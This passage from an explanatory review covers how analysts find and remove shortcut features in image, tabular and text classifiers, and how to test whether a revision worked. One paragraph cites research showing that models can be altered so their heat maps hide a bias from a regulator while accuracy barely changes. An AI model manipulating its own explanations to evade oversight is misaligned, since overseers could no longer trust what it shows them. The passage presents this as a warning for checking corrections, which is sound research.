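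The software first summarises the model as if-then rules, and the expert changes "over 30" to "over 26" in a rule for approving loans. When a 28-year-old applies, the software changes the age to 31 and runs the model again. If the model now approves the application, age was the obstacle and the bank grants the loan. If the model still rejects it, something else in the application was the problem. Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. With a hard constraint, the expert's rule applies whatever the model's second output is, which suits legal requirements.

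They tested the overlay on four standard datasets with a simulated user, whose corrections came from rules fitted to all of the data. Soft constraints usually improved accuracy between one retraining and the next, and usually did better than hard ones. Hard constraints did better on noughts and crosses, where exact rules determine the outcome, and when the model had seen only 2% of the data, since a poor model's second answer is of little use. The simulated user's rules never conflicted, which is unlikely to be true of rules from several real experts.

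Daly and colleagues describe the overlay as a patch. For pneumonia, the overlay could present each patient with asthma to the model as a patient without asthma, but a model that can infer asthma from other entries would still lower its risk estimate. The overlay also needs named variables, so a rule can't change "sandbag" to "no sandbag" in a grid of pixels.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) build the expert's rules into a neural network. Their system, CoExplain, summarises the network as a decision tree, which the user can rewrite. The software converts the new tree into a network with the same structure. Each test, such as "age over 50", becomes a pair of neurons, one for yes and one for no. If $p$ and $q$ are 1 for tests that hold and 0 for those that don't, "both hold" becomes $\max(0,\, p + q - 1)$. The network adds up alternative routes to the same answer and caps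 the sum at 1. Because the result is an ordinary network, further training can improve it. The user decides whether training may adjust only the thresholds or also rearrange the tree, and penalties keep the outcome close to what the user wrote.

In a study with 43 students and other young adults, Chen, Bai and colleagues deliberately created a disagreement by training the model on one part of each dataset and giving participants a guideline derived from another part. The tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease.

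| What participants could do | Accuracy on data like the model's training data | Accuracy on data that fit the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the tree | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit the tree by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit it with CoExplain's suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing moved the model towards the participants' knowledge and away from its training data. The gain in the last column depended on the task, and the overall difference between the three groups was not significant on that measure. CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of the accuracy lost to manual editing and cut the editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes. People who edited the tree were also much better at predicting what the model would do.

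Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether the guideline is correct. In this study, the guideline was correct for the second dataset by design. If a real expert's rule is wrong, the same process makes the model worse, and the expert will probably still understand and like the result. In an earlier study by the same team, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that matched their own reasoning to more accurate ones.

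### Correcting the memory of an image model

Some image models also have a part that people can edit. PatchCore, which detects manufacturing defects, uses a fixed neural network to convert 784 small patches of each photograph into lists of numbers. It stores a selection of patches from flawless products in a memory bank. For a new photograph, it measures how far each patch is from its nine nearest neighbours in the bank and takes the largest result as the anomaly score.

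*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) lets a quality engineer correct this memory without any model training. If PatchCore flags a flawless toothbrush, the engineer marks it "normal" and the software adds its patches to the bank, except those that resemble patches already stored. If PatchCore misses a defect, the software removes the five stored patches closest to the most unusual part of the photograph.

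They tested this on 15 kinds of product and material, measuring performance on photographs not used for the corrections. With only ten flawless examples of each to start from, corrections significantly improved detection for 12 of the 15 and harmed none. For metal nuts, AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.93. A full memory bank left less room for improvement. Four categories improved, but wire grids got worse even with the filter for redundant patches. Without the filter, three more got significantly worse.

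In a closer test on toothbrushes, all of the benefit came from adding normal patches. Removing patches did not help, because a stored patch that resembles a defect also helps the model recognize many flawless products as normal. Abbas and colleagues also tried adding a second memory for confirmed defects on three products, and it made detection much worse for two of them.

In these tests, a program that always gave the right answer stood in for the engineer. A real engineer who marks one defective item as normal could add as many as 784 bad patches to a bank that started with 78. The engineer also labels items without giving reasons, and nobody can tell from the stored numbers whether the detector responds to the bristles or to the lighting. The method therefore teaches the detector what normal products look like but does not reveal or remove any shortcut it uses.

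### How much of the model an editor needs to see

Caruana argued in 2017 that no model is safe to use on patients, however high its test score, until a human expert can understand and edit it. Wang and colleagues add that someone who changes a neural network based on an explanation controls only a small part of its behaviour, and that the change probably has unforeseen effects. In a GAM, they argue, the editor can see every prediction that an edit will alter.

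This restricts experts to data with meaningful columns. A GAM with one curve per pixel, for example, would be useless for X-rays. Chen, Bai and colleagues concede that their editable trees don't extend directly to images, sound or language. They suggest first extracting named concepts, then editing the rules that connect those concepts.

For tabular data, the argument for readable models is the stronger one. Zhong and colleagues report that sparse GAMs predict about as well as black-box models on most such datasets, so a hospital loses little accuracy by choosing one. Experts can still make wrong edits to a model they can read. The physician could see the whole asthma effect but had to guess its proper size, and the data scientists disagreed about the same loan curve. However, a readable model lets other experts find a questionable edit and reverse it.

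With images and text, experts can edit a model without seeing all of it, but they can learn the effects only by measuring them. Inspecting the memory bank would not have revealed that corrections would help with toothbrushes but harm the detection of faulty grids. Concept bottleneck models, which predict from named concepts, only partly solve this problem. A radiologist can delete "sandbag" from the list of concepts and keep "narrowed joint", but an unreadable network still computes the "narrowed joint" score. If that network learned to recognise narrowed joints partly by the sandbags in front of them, sandbags will still influence the prediction through that score.

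## Testing whether a revision worked

An analyst can revise a model by changing its data, its training or its curves, but none of these changes guarantees that the model has stopped relying on the shortcut. To find out, the analyst needs a test in which relying on the shortcut causes mistakes. The held-out data that most teams already have rarely provide such a test.

### Why the usual score misleads

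Suppose the veterinary clinic holds back X-rays of 1,000 dogs, and the sandbag agrees with the diagnosis in 960 of them. The analyst tries two revisions. Revision A makes the model ignore the sandbag. Revision B improves the heat maps but leaves the reliance on the sandbag almost as it was. This invented table shows how many dogs each model diagnoses correctly:

| Group | Dogs | Original model | Revision A | Revision B |
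|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis, sandbag | 480 | 477 | 456 | 478 |
| Arthritis, no sandbag | 20 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| Healthy, sandbag | 20 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| Healthy, no sandbag | 480 | 477 | 456 | 478 |
| Overall accuracy | 1,000 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy in the worst group | | 40% | 95% | 45% |

Judged by overall accuracy, revision B is an improvement and revision A is a mistake. The 40 exceptions make up only 4% of the test set, so a model could misdiagnose all of them and still score 96%. Revision A loses two points overall because the model no longer uses the sandbag, which does help predict arthritis at this clinic.

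Small groups give imprecise results. With 19 correct out of 20, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 75% to nearly 100%. That is precise enough to tell A from B, but choosing between two good revisions would require more exceptions.

### Tests that separate the shortcut from the label

| Test | What the analyst needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data from another site | Labelled cases from a place where the shortcut does not predict the label | The sites may share the habit, or differ in other ways that lower accuracy |
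| Groups in which shortcut and label disagree | A record of the shortcut for every test case, and enough exceptions | A few unusual cases can decide the result |
| Images with the suspect part replaced | Software that can change that part and nothing else | The model may react to traces of the editing |
| Worst-group accuracy | The same records for every group | Another group can get worse without becoming the worst |
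| New material that follows the same rule | A rule simple enough to express in a different form | Few medical tasks have one |

Tao and Shokri used the last kind of test. They trained networks on 100 pictures of triangles pointing up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of such triangles. Accuracy, which can be compared without a heat map, was 67% with training on labels alone, 61% with an input-gradient penalty, and 86% with their own method.

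Testing across sites is more realistic for medicine and can reveal large drops in performance. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from two imaging centres. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre; in the test data, 90% came from the other. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when neither set linked centre and disease. In a second task, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. Reversing the link between beam direction and disease in the test data gave an AUC of 0.20, far below the chance level of 0.5, so the network was systematically wrong. This is a severe test, because a real second hospital would seldom reverse a shortcut so completely.

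The team also tried several ways of training networks to use the regions that experts had marked. For pneumonia, the quality of the predictions and the quality of the heat maps came apart:

| Training | AUC with the link reversed | Overlap of heat map and marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, another gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
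| ActDiff, which makes the network's features similar with and without the surroundings | 0.68 | 0.08 |

An overlap of 1 would be a perfect match. The network with the best heat maps predicted no better than chance, and the one with the best predictions had slightly worse heat maps than the ordinary network. The datasets were small and the shifts extreme, so the mismatch may be smaller elsewhere. Viviano and colleagues also chose their settings using validation data in which the link was already reversed. Few analysts have such data, and those who do need to hold some back for the final test.

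### Clean heat maps and unchanged behaviour

A small change to the linear arthritis model shows how a network can satisfy an explanation penalty and still use the shortcut. Let $x_1$ again stand for the narrowed joint and $x_2$ for the sandbag, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let the score be

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2g(x_2), \qquad g(x_2) = \frac{3x_2 - x_2^3}{2}.$$

The curve $g$ is $1$ at $x_2 = 1$ and $-1$ at $x_2 = -1$, and its slope, $\tfrac{3}{2}(1 - x_2^2)$, is zero at both points. Every real X-ray has one of these two values of $x_2$, so the gradient for the sandbag is zero on every training image, and so is Ross and colleagues' penalty. But removing the sandbag from the X-ray of an arthritic dog lowers the score from 3 to $-1$, and the probability of arthritis from 95% to 27%. The penalty misses this effect, which is the one the clinic cares about, because it measures only the effect of a tiny change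 in $x_2$.

Something similar happens in language models. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added a penalty to make attention in the network's top layer, which shows how much each word position contributes at that stage, match the words that justified each label. Agreement with those words, on a scale where 100 means that every justifying word ranks above every other word, rose from 35.6 to 78.6 when measured by top-layer attention. It changed by less than half a point when measured by four of the five other attribution methods, and rose from 59.0 to 64.5 when measured by the fifth.

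The network could do this because its lower layers had mixed information between positions. By the top layer, the position of "loved" also carried information about the rest of the sentence, so attention to it did not show that the network relied on that word. Accuracy on reviews from other sources still improved slightly, mostly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Someone who looked only at the attention scores and the accuracy would have concluded that the predictions improved because the network had better reasons for them.

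Ferreira and colleagues made the network rely more on the justifying words by forcing the penalty close to its minimum and applying it to attention combined across all layers. Agreement then rose under every method, but classification got worse on all the datasets they tested. They studied one task and one pre-trained network, so the effect on classification may differ for others.

Developers can also change heat maps on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered three image classifiers so that their heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. They had in mind a developer who hides a model's bias from a regulator instead of removing it. The manipulation also worked on images the networks had not trained on and on attribution methods it had not targeted. *Discriminative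 Feature Attributions* (2023) likewise reports that manipulating models' input gradients left accuracy unchanged but also made SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps uninterpretable.

A correction should therefore never be checked only with the method used to make it. A second heat map can help, as it did in exposing the problem in the review classifiers. But related methods can fail together, as they did under deliberate manipulation, so agreement between two heat maps is weak evidence that a correction worked. At least one check should change the input and measure how the prediction changes.

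### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Even a sound test of the sandbag can miss damage elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars to study models with two shortcuts. Models must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. Only one image in 400 has neither match.

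The table gives accuracy on data like the training data, then the change from that figure, in percentage points, when one or both cues mislead:

| Training | Accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, told the backgrounds | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Resampling, told the objects | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
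| Group DRO, told both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Group DRO gives more weight in training to whichever group has the highest loss. With only the background labels, it reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds but more than doubled the loss of accuracy from a misleading object. Resampling with only the object labels made the background problem about four times as large. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and learns how to combine them. It avoided worsening one shortcut while correcting another, but it requires knowing in advance which kinds of shortcut to alter. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the test set has 500 images, or about 125 for each combination of cues, so differences of a point or two mean little.

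Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, but none of the validation pictures do. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered a common network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The team then retrained only the network's final layer. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary retraining, but by 36 points after retraining designed to reduce the network's dependence on texture.

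Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple model in which cues vote. Each cue has a strength $s$, and the margin for a group of examples is

$$M = s_{\text{proper}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j,$$

where the sums cover the shortcuts the model still uses. The prediction is correct if $M$ is positive. Suppose the narrowed joint has a strength of 3 and the sandbag 4, and the arthritis model also relies on a metal letter in the picture, with a strength of 4. For arthritic dogs, removing the sandbag's influence has these effects:

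| What the X-ray shows besides the joint | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbag and letter | 11 | 7 |
| Letter only | 3 | 7 |
| Sandbag only | 3 | −1 |
| Neither | −5 | −1 |

The worst margin improves from −5 to −1, but the model now misdiagnoses dogs with a sandbag and no letter, which it had diagnosed correctly because the sandbag helped outweigh the missing letter. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm a particular group. The analyst doesn't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the proper evidence outweighs those that remain.

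Neural networks followed the rule fairly well. In photographs of birds with a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Removing the background's influence raised this to 93.4%, and removing the watermark's influence as well raised it to 98.2%. But removing only the background's influence lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds for which only the watermark was misleading, a loss that worst-group accuracy would not have shown.

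### What newer methods achieve

Alavi's method, PEEL, tests candidate edits on the model, retrains it on those that change its score, and repeats the process. The comparison on UrbanCars gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | What it needs | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing extra | 20.0% |
| Group DRO | Labels for both shortcuts | 80.5% |
| ShortcutProbe (2025) | Class labels on validation data | 88.5% |
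| PEEL, exact edits | Software that can swap the backgrounds and objects | 94.1% |
| PEEL, generated edits | An AI image editor | 72.0% |

The exact edits were possible because researchers had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With generated edits, which are closer to what a hospital could use, the result varied from 65% to 77% between runs. On CelebA, a collection of portraits in which hair colour is linked to gender, generated edits gave 42.8%, no better than the 44.8% from ordinary training. The system usually identified the right shortcut, but the editor often failed to change it. Depending on the dataset, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits switched the kind of background. ShortcutProbe's results were also uneven, with no gain on two other datasets.

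Edits that change too much are more harmful than edits that change too little. Alavi deliberately let through some edits that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. When these made up 5% of the edits and training corrected only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Inspecting a sample would have revealed the problem, since all 50 edits of this type that Alavi audited were bad.

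Correcting concepts in a bottleneck model has brought large but incomplete gains. On CelebA, with a language model judging the concepts, Enouen and Galhotra raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Deleting the rejected concepts without retraining lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, to 6.5%, but cut average accuracy to 19.9%, a drop that measuring only the worst group would have missed.

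### What an explanation is worth

These tests cost time and data, so the analyst has to decide which are worth running. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision. The decision has an unknown state $s$, a choice of actions $a$ and a payoff $u(a, s)$. The value of a piece of evidence $v$ to someone who uses it perfectly is

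$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid v]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)],$$

the expected payoff of the best action after seeing the evidence, minus that of the best action without it.

In the clinic, the unknown state could be whether the model relies on the sandbag, and the analyst puts the chance of that at 30%. Releasing the model has a value of 100 if it is sound and 0 if it relies on the sandbag. Repairing it first takes time, so its value is 80 in either case. Without evidence, releasing has an average value of 70, which is less than 80, so the analyst repairs the model.

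Suppose a heat map highlights the sandbag for 90% of faulty models but also for 60% of sound ones. It will highlight the bag 69% of the time, and repairing is still the best choice when it does. When it doesn't, the chance of a fault drops to about 10%, and releasing the model has an expected payoff of about 90. The average payoff is 83.2, so the heat map is worth 3.2. Editing the bag out and measuring the prediction might detect 95% of faulty models and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. That test is worth 12.1, close to the 14 that certainty would be worth. If training has forced the heat map to look clean, it is the same for sound and faulty models and is worth nothing.

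Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from an input and its prediction gives no new information to an ideal reasoner who already has both. People benefit only because they cannot extract all the information themselves. The proof does not apply to the clinic's decision, because the unknown there is the model. Two models can give the same prediction for different reasons, so an explanation can provide information that the prediction does not.

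They also distinguish the possible value of an explanation from the value of the part people don't already know and from its measured effect on their decisions. The differences can be large. In their reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, heat maps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. In another test, a language model standing in for a human auditor judged whether a classifier's training data had included toxic comments. The three most important sparse autoencoder features contained nearly all the useful information, yet showing them to the auditor raised its accuracy by only 2 points, and showing it five features raised accuracy by 4.

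For debugging, Guo and colleagues treat the revised model as the action and its accuracy on new data as the payoff. If those data contain the same shortcut, revision B will have a higher payoff than revision A. The clinic should therefore define the payoff as accuracy on the dogs it expects to treat, including those at clinics with other habits.

### A protocol for testing a revision

1. Before changing anything, the analyst records the suspected feature, the expert's reason for rejecting it and a measurable prediction. For example, removing the sandbag might now lower the predicted probability of arthritis by 40 points on average, and should lower it by less than 2 points after the revision. The analyst also sets aside test data that will play no part in choosing settings.

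2. After the revision, the analyst tests the prediction with a method that played no part in the correction, preferably by changing the input. Any large edit can move a model's score, so the comparison should be with an irrelevant edit of the same kind, such as swapping one water background for another. When Alavi used generic changes as the comparison, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits. With edits of the same kind, it confirmed none.

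3. The analyst reports accuracy and the number of cases for every combination of known shortcuts, next to the average. An expert should look at any group that got worse, even if the worst group improved.

4. The analyst then interprets the revised model from the beginning, because removing one shortcut can bring out another. Ordinary retraining gave the bird classifier new background concepts, and in one of Alavi's runs the watermark came to light only after the background had lost its influence.

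5. The loop can stop when no suspect edit moves the model's score more than an irrelevant one does. Counting changed diagnoses instead can end it too early, because several shortcuts can cover for one another. In a test with eight planted shortcuts, that count found nothing in three of five runs, while changes in the score revealed all eight. The analyst can also stop sooner, if another round would cost more than it could add to the decision. Either way, the result covers only the shortcuts that someone thought to test.
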